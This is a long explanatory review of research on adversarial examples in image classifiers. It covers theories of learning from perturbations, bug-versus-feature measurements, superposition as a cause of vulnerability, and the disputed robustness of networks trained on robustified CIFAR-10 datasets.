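Kumano and colleagues gave the first mathematical explanation of learning from perturbations. Their 2024 theory covers a network with one hidden layer, trained indefinitely on two classes labelled +1 and −1. They assume that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩ of any two is close to zero. The inner product is the sum of the products of matching pixel values.

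Under these conditions, the network's decision is the sign of a simple sum over the training images:

s(z) = Σ λₙ · yₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here z is the image to classify, and the weights λₙ are positive. The network in effect compares z with every training image and counts each similarity for or against a class according to the label. The attack that changes s most efficiently moves an image along

q = Σ λₙ · yₙ · xₙ

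or in the opposite direction, depending on the target. **A single perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of all the training images**, with the images of one class added and those of the other subtracted. It can look like noise to people and still contain information about both classes.

Suppose each image xₙ receives a perturbation of length ε towards its target tₙ. A second network trained on the results makes its decisions by the sign of

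weighted average of tₙ · ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + (ε / ‖q‖) · s(z)

The first part comes from the visible images with their new labels, and the second from the perturbations. Each perturbation points in the direction tₙ · q, and training multiplies it by the label tₙ. Since tₙ · tₙ = 1, the perturbations all contribute in the direction q and together reproduce the first network's score s(z). With random targets, the contributions of the visible images largely cancel.

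For a test image that is slightly similar to many training images, the ratio of the second part to the first grows in proportion to the square root of the number of training images. The two networks then give the same answer. They may disagree on a test image that closely resembles a few training images and has little in common with the rest, because the wrong labels of those few images can dominate.

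The theorem's assumptions are far from the conditions of the original experiment. If all N training images have the same length, the theorem requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/(3N). Two CIFAR-10 classes have 10,000 training images, so the cosine would have to be below 1/30,000. A space of 3,072 dimensions cannot contain that many images so close to perpendicular. The theorem also requires the perturbation budget to shrink as the training set grows, which Kumano and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

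Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop the orthogonality and budget assumptions and instead assume a hidden layer so wide that its weights hardly change during training. The network then behaves almost like a linear model. The required width grows with at least the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that would be more than nine million hidden units, ignoring constants and other factors, although about 100 were enough in the paper's experiments on artificial data.

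In the wide network, a perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on images that activate many of the same hidden units as the attacked image. For random targets, the paper proves that a network trained on the perturbations alone agrees with the original network on any input for which two simplified scores, one for each network, have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. The theorem holds for any data distribution, but the distribution determines how many inputs meet these conditions.

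Kumano and colleagues present both papers as support for the view that perturbations contain class features. The mathematics also supports Wallace's interpretation. In the first paper, the formula reproduces s(z) even if s(z) does not capture a pattern that holds for new data. The result in the second paper concerns whether the new network can mimic the old one, and it does not require the old one to be accurate.

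In the first paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 images of random noise with random labels, so there were no useful features to learn. They then used the network to perturb 10,000 new noise images towards random targets. A second network trained on these perturbed images gave 99% of the original 1,000 images their original labels, compared with about 50% when the new images were not perturbed. The perturbations had therefore passed on labels that the first network had memorised.

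The two interpretations are therefore compatible. The proofs describe how one network can pass its decision rule to another through perturbations. If that rule works on new images, the perturbations must contain information that helps classify those images. The CIFAR-10 results support this part of the feature hypothesis. When Kumano and colleagues added perturbations to pure noise instead of photographs, networks trained on the resulting images still classified 28% to 33% of MNIST test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, the same method did no better than guessing, perhaps because noise differs too much from photographs.

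Neither interpretation establishes that the transmitted features are non-robust, and the first paper explicitly does not address that question. The proof is also least informative about the fixed rule, which provides the best evidence for non-robust features. With two classes, the fixed rule reverses every label, so the visible images no longer cancel out. They push the new network away from the old one's answers, and in the paper's general analysis this effect grows as fast as the effect of the perturbations. Kumano and colleagues explain why the new network can still succeed by assuming that each image has a robust and a non-robust part and that standard networks use only the non-robust part, which is much of what D_det was meant to test.

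## Adversarial examples that use no feature of the data

A perturbation can pass on a network's decision rule even if the rule captures no real pattern in the data. One way to tell whether a perturbation exploits a real pattern or a quirk of one training run is to try it on other networks trained for the same task. If it exploits a real pattern, it should fool every other network that has learned that pattern, not only the original one.

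### The transfer argument

Ilyas and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Non-robust features belong to the data distribution, so networks trained on separate samples probably learn many of the same ones. An attack that reverses such a feature for one network also reverses it for the others.

A test by Ilyas and colleagues on five architectures fits this explanation, since those that learned most from a ResNet-50's perturbations in D_det were also fooled most often by its adversarial examples. The trend held when they counted an attack as transferring only if the second network chose the attacker's target class. This stricter criterion matters because a merely fragile network would make all sorts of errors, not the particular one the attacker chose. Even so, architectures that resemble the ResNet-50 might share its quirks as well as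 its features.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made against adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made against standard networks, even though adversarially trained networks should rely less on non-robust features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that plain PGD attacks transfer more strongly between adversarially trained classifiers than between standard ones, where transfer is weak. *Defense That Attacks* attributes the difference to adversarially trained networks focusing on object-level features that most networks share, while perturbations made against a standard network fit that network too closely. Transfer is therefore evidence that networks share features, some of which may be fairly robust.

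### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran set out to make adversarial examples with no trace of the target class. Ordinary PGD might turn a dog into an airplane partly by making the picture bluer, since airplanes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten extra copies of the attacked network f from different random starting weights and chose the perturbation that minimises

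L(f, x + δ, t) + average over the copies of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The first term pushes the prediction of f towards the target class t. The second keeps the predictions of the copies fᵢ at the correct class y, so it penalises any change that would also push them towards t.

All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them, then built a version of D_det from them and trained another network on it. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2, and the latter is five times the ℓ2 budget in the original experiment.

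| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new copy | Accuracy after training on D_det | Shifted labels after training on D_det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, Nakkiran | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, Nakkiran | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last column gives the share of test images for which the network predicted the label that the fixed rule assigns to the visible object. Networks trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned almost nothing except to match visible objects to their wrong labels.

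*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment and obtained 7.8% for D_det. It also tried random targets, which gave 11.3%, about the same as guessing. The random version is the cleaner test because Nakkiran's second term can strengthen the patterns of the original class, and in D_det this would teach the new network to connect those patterns more firmly with the wrong label. With random targets, the original class has almost no relation to the new label, so strengthening its patterns does little harm. The network still learned almost nothing, which suggests that these perturbations lack useful patterns of the target class.

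Ilyas and colleagues replied that both kinds of adversarial example exist, so fixing the bugs that cause one kind would not remove the kind that comes from features of the data. They also added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of how well perturbations transfer between models against how well models learn from them. The dataset fell on the existing trend line, since its perturbations did not transfer and models did not learn from them.

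They also replied, less convincingly, that if PGD added only faint traces of non-robust features, a network trained on D_det would still rely mainly on the visible objects, and their network did not. But in Nakkiran's run with ordinary ℓ∞ PGD, the network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one (40.4% versus 23.7%). Which cue a network relies on more seems to depend on the attack and the training settings.

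### Bugs in data without fragile patterns

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no non-robust features. Every image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

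The network was robust after one pass through the training set and became fragile later. To fit a wrongly labelled white image surrounded by correctly labelled ones, the network has to change its output sharply over a very short distance. Nakkiran found that the network becomes fragile only when both the pixels and the labels are noisy.

This example shows a problem with the 2019 definition, which counts any function of the input as a feature. The fragile network's own output is then a useful, non-robust feature, because it predicts the label well on clean images and an attack can reverse it. Nakkiran objected more generally that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every distribution has non-robust features under this definition, whatever its data are like. An adversarial bug can use "no feature" of the data only under a narrower definition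 of a feature.

### Measuring features with an ensemble

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers a practical criterion: a perturbation changes a feature of the data if it changes how retrained copies of the network see the image. The researchers trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their predicted probabilities. They then scored each successful attack by

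JS(prediction for x, prediction for x + δ) / typical JS between the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The denominator is the average distance between the ensemble's predictions for clean images of the original class and clean images of the target class. It corrects for the larger distances that more confident networks produce. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the ensemble's predictions as much as replacing the image with a natural image of the target class would on average. A score near zero indicates a bug in the attacked network.

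For example, suppose the ensemble normally gives a cat picture 95% for "cat" and 5% for "dog", and the reverse for a dog picture. If an attack on the cat picture changes the ensemble's prediction to 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", the score is about 0.10.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the table gives the share of successful targeted ℓ∞ PGD attacks that scored below 0.10. The third column is for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method explained below.

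| Budget | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On the standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget look like bugs, and almost none do at 8/255. The researchers infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than exploiting a feature, but that PGD tends to exploit features once the budget is large enough. This helps reconcile Nakkiran's result with the original one. Bugs are common, but an attacker with a normal budget mostly finds features unless the attack is designed to avoid them.

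The high shares for adversarial training are misleading on their own, because few attacks on that network succeed. At 5/255, attacks lowered its accuracy from 87.8% to 78.8%, so they fooled it on roughly 9 images in 100, about 4 of them through bugs. Attacks fooled the standard network on about 93 images in 100, about 14 of them through bugs. But at 8/255, bugs fooled the adversarially trained network on about 10 images in 100 and the standard network on fewer than one, because nearly all attacks on the standard network now change features.

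An attack can get a low score even if it uses a real feature. Some images lie so close to a network's decision boundary that slightly weakening a real feature changes the predicted label. The same change would affect the copies, but their boundaries lie in slightly different places, so their predictions would hardly move. Such cases should be most common at small budgets, where the measure counts the most bugs.

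A separate check supports the distinction at a large budget of 16/255. The networks had trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, which encourages them to use patterns that survive these changes. When the researchers applied the same random changes to the adversarial examples, ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

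The measure assumes that copies of a network trained from different starting weights develop similar decision boundaries, because they learn the same predictive patterns. The paper accepts that this may fail where training runs vary a lot, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum. The measure would also count a quirk shared by every ResNet-50 as a feature of the data, and would treat a real pattern as a bug if only one copy learned it. All the copies train on the same images, so they could also learn the same chance patterns in that sample. In the black-and-white task, for instance, every copy would have to memorise the same wrong labels, so the measure might count some of Nakkiran's bugs as features.

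### Sharpness and bugs

The same paper plotted the loss around individual images. Around bugs, the loss for the target class had a sharp minimum, so small random changes to the image raised it quickly. Around adversarial examples that change features, the loss was about as smooth as it was around natural images.

This suggested a test with SAM, which looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly:

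min over θ of E[ max over ‖ν‖ ≤ r of L(θ + ν, x, y) ]

The objective of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles that of adversarial training, but the worst-case change ν applies to the network's parameters instead of the image. In 2024 Yihao Zhang and colleagues found that SAM gives some robustness to small perturbations without reducing clean accuracy, and suggested that it leads networks to learn more robust features.

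*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports the same small gain. At a budget of 1/255, accuracy under attack was 79.1% with SAM and 66.5% without it, but at 5/255 it was 0.7% with or without SAM. SAM also cut the share of low-scoring attacks by more than half at budgets up to 5/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

To see whether the features had become more robust, the researchers used the ensemble's gradients to find the smallest perturbation that changes shared features enough to fool the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 size of this perturbation was 0.38 with standard training, 0.38 with SAM and 1.61 with adversarial training. SAM therefore seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust.

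The researchers compared SAM-trained networks with copies that also used SAM. If SAM makes separate training runs more alike, the scores would rise even with the same number of bugs. However, the better accuracy at 1/255 suggests that SAM removed at least some real weaknesses.

### Superposition

Vulnerability might also come from the way networks store features, as well as from bugs in one network or features in the data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks that represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which they called superposition. A network can store each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. Any further features must overlap with others, so activating one feature slightly activates those it overlaps with. This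 is called interference.

Their toy model takes a list of feature values x, compresses it with a matrix W and tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Without superposition, the row of WᵀW that reconstructs the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …), so only that feature affects the result. With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative numbers, so other features interfere. When most features are usually zero, this interference is rarely large, and a negative bias b can filter out much of it because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then benefits from storing the extra features.

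An attacker can activate many interfering features at once, a combination that natural data almost never contain. Suppose a layer stores five features in two dimensions, arranged as a regular pentagon. The first feature's dot products with all five features, itself included, are about (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). An attacker who changes only the other four features can shift the first feature's value, before the ReLU, by up to 1.22 times the ℓ2 size of the change, whereas the shift would be zero if the features did not overlap.

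Elhage and colleagues attacked toy models with ℓ2 perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. More data would not remove this vulnerability, because superposition remains the best solution for the toy model even with unlimited data. The researchers were nevertheless "hesitant to speculate" about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

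### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and varied how often each feature was active. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Changing how often features are active also changes the data, so this result alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. They therefore trained other toy models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which made the models more robust. This reduced superposition without changing the underlying data, and average interference was about twice as high in the standard models as in the robust ones.

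Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a large network, so for ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could only test how adversarial training affects it. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many of the learned directions in the last stage as clean images did.

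However, a good score on several common tests does not show that a sparse autoencoder has found a network's real features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well on these tests as fully trained ones.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training sometimes has the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted how many features share a layer's total activation and divided by the number of neurons. If 200 features share the activation equally in a layer of 100 neurons, the result is 2. Adversarial training lowered this number for hard tasks or small networks, but could raise it for easy tasks in networks with spare capacity. ImageNet is a hard task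 for a ResNet-18, so the two papers' results may be compatible. But networks can become more robust while superposition increases, so reducing superposition cannot be the only way to make them robust.

### Interference and transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which they could recompute the true class after every attack. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network must squeeze the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. For a linear network with encoder matrix W, the best ℓ2 perturbation from class j to class k points along

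Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where wⱼ and wₖ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. PGD attacks matched this direction closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is just the gradient of a linear classifier and holds with or without interference.

Widening the layer gives much better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks at each budget produced no adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. The narrow network had therefore been vulnerable because of the compression, not because of a fragile pattern in the task.

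Interference can also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different starting weights and varied the correlations in the training data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

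The arrangements have to match only up to a rotation, because rotating all the directions in a hidden layer leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the same change to the input still works. A change to the hidden activations would have to be rotated too. This fits *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), in which perturbations of images transferred between classifiers but perturbations of hidden activations hardly did.

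The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers and used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack aimed at one class would affect the others. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also 58.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. A two-dimensional layer has so few directions that an attack on one class is almost bound to affect the others in a predictable way.

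But a network can become compressed without a narrow layer. When the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### A rival or a complement to the feature account

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) combines the two accounts. Its toy data contained 30 strong features, labelled robust, and 70 weak ones, labelled non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which standard training kept all 100. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store.

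The data made this outcome very likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the strong ones reached 6. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input norm, or roughly 1, so an attacker could change a weak feature by several times its largest value. The toy model also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so the experiment cannot show that the dropped features were useful for classification.

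Stevinson and colleagues disagree with the feature account on one point, arguing that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. The 2019 definition can accommodate this, because a feature's value with interference and its value without interference are different functions of the input, and the first may be non-robust even if the second is robust. But the fragility then comes from the network, much as in Goh's mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one.

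The results on D_det therefore pose a problem for superposition too. If interference were arbitrary, a new network could not learn the target classes from it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", which another network could learn from if its own features interfere in a similar way. A version of D_det built for Stevinson and colleagues' task would test this, since a sufficiently wide network has no adversarial examples on that task.

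Each cause can also operate without the other. The linear classifier in the Tsipras model has no hidden layer, so it cannot superpose features, but it still fails under attack because it uses the average of the weak coordinates. In the task by Stevinson and colleagues, a wide network is safe but a narrow one trained on the same data is not. Superposition is therefore better seen as a complement to the feature account than as a replacement for it. Researchers do not know how much it contributes in ordinary image classifiers, because they cannot yet change superposition in them while holding everything else fixed.

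## Networks trained on images stripped of non-robust features

If standard networks are vulnerable because they use non-robust features, removing those features from the training images should make the networks more robust, even with standard training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction with a "robustified" training set.

### Rebuilding images from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each image from the features of an adversarially trained network, meaning the activations g(x) of its last hidden layer. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to solve

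min over x′ of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

Each CIFAR-10 image took 1,000 steps. The finished image x′ produces nearly the same inputs to the network's final classifier as x does, and it takes the label of x. No perturbation budget limits the changes, so an image that began as a ship may end up looking like a frog.

The unrelated starting image is meant to keep non-robust features out of the new training set. An adversarially trained network largely ignores brittle patterns, so matching its activations should leave those of the starting image unchanged. These patterns don't help predict the new label, because the starting image was chosen at random. The method assumes that gradient descent changes only the features the network uses. If drawing the outline of a frog also creates the fine edges typical of frogs, some brittle but useful features will get back into the set.

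As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. Because tiny changes to the pixels can move a standard network's activations a long way, the images in the control set still look like their starting images, and most of the labels look wrong.

The table compares networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited by an ℓ2 budget.

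| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The network trained on the robustified set was much more robust than the other two networks with standard training. The pattern also held for architectures other than the one used to build the sets, so the images do not simply encode the weights of the source network. When the robustified images were built from random noise instead of another photograph, the network trained on them still reached 84.10% accuracy on clean images and 29.40% against attacks with a budget of 0.5.

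The control network's clean accuracy is well above the 63.3% of the network trained on D_rand, the set of images perturbed towards random classes. Matching a whole list of activations may pass on more information than pushing an image towards a single class.

The network trained on the robustified set was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. To find out why, Ilyas and colleagues attacked this network on three sets of images with a budget of 0.25. It correctly classified 77.33% of the robustified training images, 62.49% of robustified test images and 48.27% of ordinary test images. About half of the total drop comes from moving to unseen images, and half from the difference between robustified images and photographs.

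Engstrom and colleagues explained that the experiment was meant to show that a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples depends partly on the dataset. Some researchers had blamed a particular part of standard training, such as the optimiser or the network architecture. Training on the robustified set kept all these parts and still produced a fairly robust network, so none of them makes a network vulnerable on every dataset.

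### Robustness that disappears under AutoAttack

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, built a robustified version of CIFAR-10 using an ℓ∞ adversarially trained network. They trained four architectures on it and attacked the resulting networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, first with PGD and then with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks introduced in 2020.

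| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% |

The small CNN's result under PGD was already suspicious, since the same architecture scored only 31.49% after adversarial training. Drops this large had happened before, when AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than 30 percentage points in 8 of the 49 cases that Croce and Hein examined.

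Tsilivis and colleagues traced the failure to overconfidence. As training went on, the loss on correctly classified test images and its gradient both shrank towards zero, which left PGD without a useful direction. The networks became extremely confident about nearly every test image, including those they got wrong. An adversarially trained network was, if anything, less confident than its accuracy justified.

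Results from the individual attacks in AutoAttack support this diagnosis. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained the small CNN on the robustified set that the 2019 researchers had published. It kept 60.02% accuracy under the version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% under a version whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores, and to 0.07% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Small perturbations could therefore still fool the network, but ordinary PGD failed to find them.

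They had met the same problem in a method of their own, called adv-KIP. Adversarial training looks for network parameters that withstand attacks, while adv-KIP looks for training images that produce a model that withstands them:

min over D of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_D, x + δ, y) ]

Here f_D is the model trained on the dataset D. Finding f_D for a neural network would take a full training run after every change to the images, so the researchers used a form of kernel regression that approximates very wide networks and has an exact formula for the trained model. A small CNN trained on the optimised MNIST images was 97.17% accurate under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but 0.00% accurate under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained CNN was still 88.77% accurate under AutoAttack.

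### The dispute over norms and data augmentation

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack. Ilyas and colleagues tested their network only against ℓ2 attacks, with budgets of up to 0.5. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, so a network could fail against an attack of that size and still be as robust as the 2019 paper reported.

But Tsilivis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the published set with ℓ2 budgets of 64/255 and 128/255, which are almost exactly 0.25 and 0.5. Across architectures, accuracy ranged from 7% to 26% at the smaller budget and from 0.2% to 7% at the larger one. These figures are well below the original 48.20% and 21.85%, so the choice of norm does not fully explain the difference.

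Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, pointed to another difference, which was that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without the usual data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Li and colleagues trained networks on an ℓ2 robustified set with different kinds of augmentation and attacked them with AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | Clean | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 4/255 |
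|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

Augmentation more than doubled robust accuracy, while clean accuracy rose by less than five percentage points. The best ℓ2 result, 20.76%, is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues, who also used augmentation, measured with PGD. PGD also overestimated robust accuracy by less in this setting. At the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Li and colleagues measured 14.35% accuracy with PGD and 12.37% with AutoAttack.

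The 2019 paper gives another reason to think that the network's robustness was real. It reports attacks using up to 2,500 steps of PGD, and others using a loss that compares the class scores directly and so does not vanish when a network is overconfident. With a budget of 0.25, accuracy levelled off at 48.27% in both cases.

Other training choices may have made the later networks look worse. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks that Tsilivis and colleagues tested were trained for 2,000 epochs, compared with 50 for those of Li and colleagues, and long training gives a network more time to become overconfident. Tsilivis and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under PGD, which could favour networks with vanishing gradients.

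The robustified set probably produces some real robustness against small ℓ2 perturbations with suitable training, but accuracy of about 20% at a budget of 0.5 is far below the 70.90% of the adversarially trained source model. Li and colleagues considered this robustness limited and concluded that the vulnerability may not come from the data alone.

### Non-robust features return

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment in 2026 with an ℓ∞ source network and looked for the cause of the remaining gap. The researchers used targeted PGD with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the robustified set reached 84.5% accuracy on clean images. The table gives accuracy under attack.

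| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | Trained on robustified set | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3/255 | 3.7% | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 61.6% |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 82.1% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 4.0% | 12.7% | 63.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the benefit is large at 3/255 and almost gone at 8/255, the budget the source network was trained to resist. Tsilivis and colleagues found that PGD can miss perturbations that would fool the network, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than 42.2% and 2.0%.

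One possible cause of the remaining vulnerability was adversarial bugs, which are quirks of a single network that match no pattern in the data. Training on robustified images might teach a network robust features without preventing bugs, whereas adversarial training partly prevents them. The researchers checked this with their ensemble measure, which tests whether an attack also changes the predictions of retrained copies. At a perturbation size of 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 seemed to exploit bugs. The rest changed patterns that the copies had also learned, so the network seemed to have learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them.

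To check, the researchers built a second robustified set from the network trained on the first. If that network had robust features, matching its activations should have required visible changes to the images, as it had with the adversarially trained network. But the new images looked much like their starting images, as they do in the control set made with a standard network. The same happened on SVHN.

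This second set confirms that both the network's internal features and its final predictions are fragile. It is weaker evidence that these features are useful, because the comparison depends on how the images look. Training another network on the second set and measuring how well it classifies ordinary photographs would test their usefulness more directly. The ensemble measure is open to a similar doubt, since copies trained on the same robustified images could also share quirks that the image-building procedure introduced.

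According to the paper, the non-robust features returned because a dataset does not determine how a network computes a feature. The paper cites evidence that robust features are often made up of many useful non-robust ones. Suppose a robustified picture of a truck shows clear wheels. The adversarially trained network might detect them by their large dark shapes, while a new network might use the fine edges around the rims. Both methods predict "truck" equally well on the training images, so standard training does not favor the more robust one.

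### What remains of the original claim

The training images affect robustness. The robustified and control sets were made by the same procedure, and the networks were trained in the same way, but accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 was 48.20% for networks trained on the robustified set and 0.82% for those trained on the control set. The later tests found a smaller effect, but it remained, at least for small budgets and networks trained with augmentation. The choice of source network also matters. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that when the source network had improved adversarial training, standard training on the resulting robustified set gave more accurate and more robust networks.

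The stronger claim, that standard training on such a set is enough to make a network robust, has not held up. But the images may still have contained non-robust features, so the experiment is a poor test of what would happen without them, and it does not refute the idea that they cause adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues also cite Nakkiran's black and white images, on which a standard network stayed robust if the labels were correct. That is cleaner evidence that vulnerability depends on the data, although the images are far simpler than photographs.

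Researchers are still trying to create training data that makes networks robust, now mostly through dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) designs the synthetic images so that training on them imitates the course of adversarial training, and reports more robust networks without further adversarial training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, focus on the images that an attack brings closest to a wrong label, and improve on earlier robust distillation methods by an average of 2.8% across six attacks. They also warn that results in this field depend heavily on the attack and its budget.

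## What non-robust features consist of and whether people can see them

Training on perturbed or robustified images can show that networks learn non-robust features, but not what those features look like. Very fine detail is an obvious candidate, because people tend to overlook it and a small perturbation can change it.

### Fine detail

Any image can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. The low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes of colour, and the high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones.

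Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone but wrongly from the low frequencies alone. People can see barely anything in the high-frequency versions, while the low-frequency versions look almost the same to them as the originals. The researchers picked these images to illustrate the effect, so these examples don't show how often it happens.

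They also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each image and tested them on complete images. Networks trained on low frequencies scored between 61.7% and 77.1%, depending on the cut-off. Networks trained on high frequencies, which carry fine detail, scored 20.0% at the lowest cut-off and 9% to 13% at the three higher ones, which is about the same as guessing. The complete test images also contained strong low frequencies that were absent from these networks' training images and may have drowned out whatever the networks had learned, so the low scores don't show that fine detail is useless for classification.

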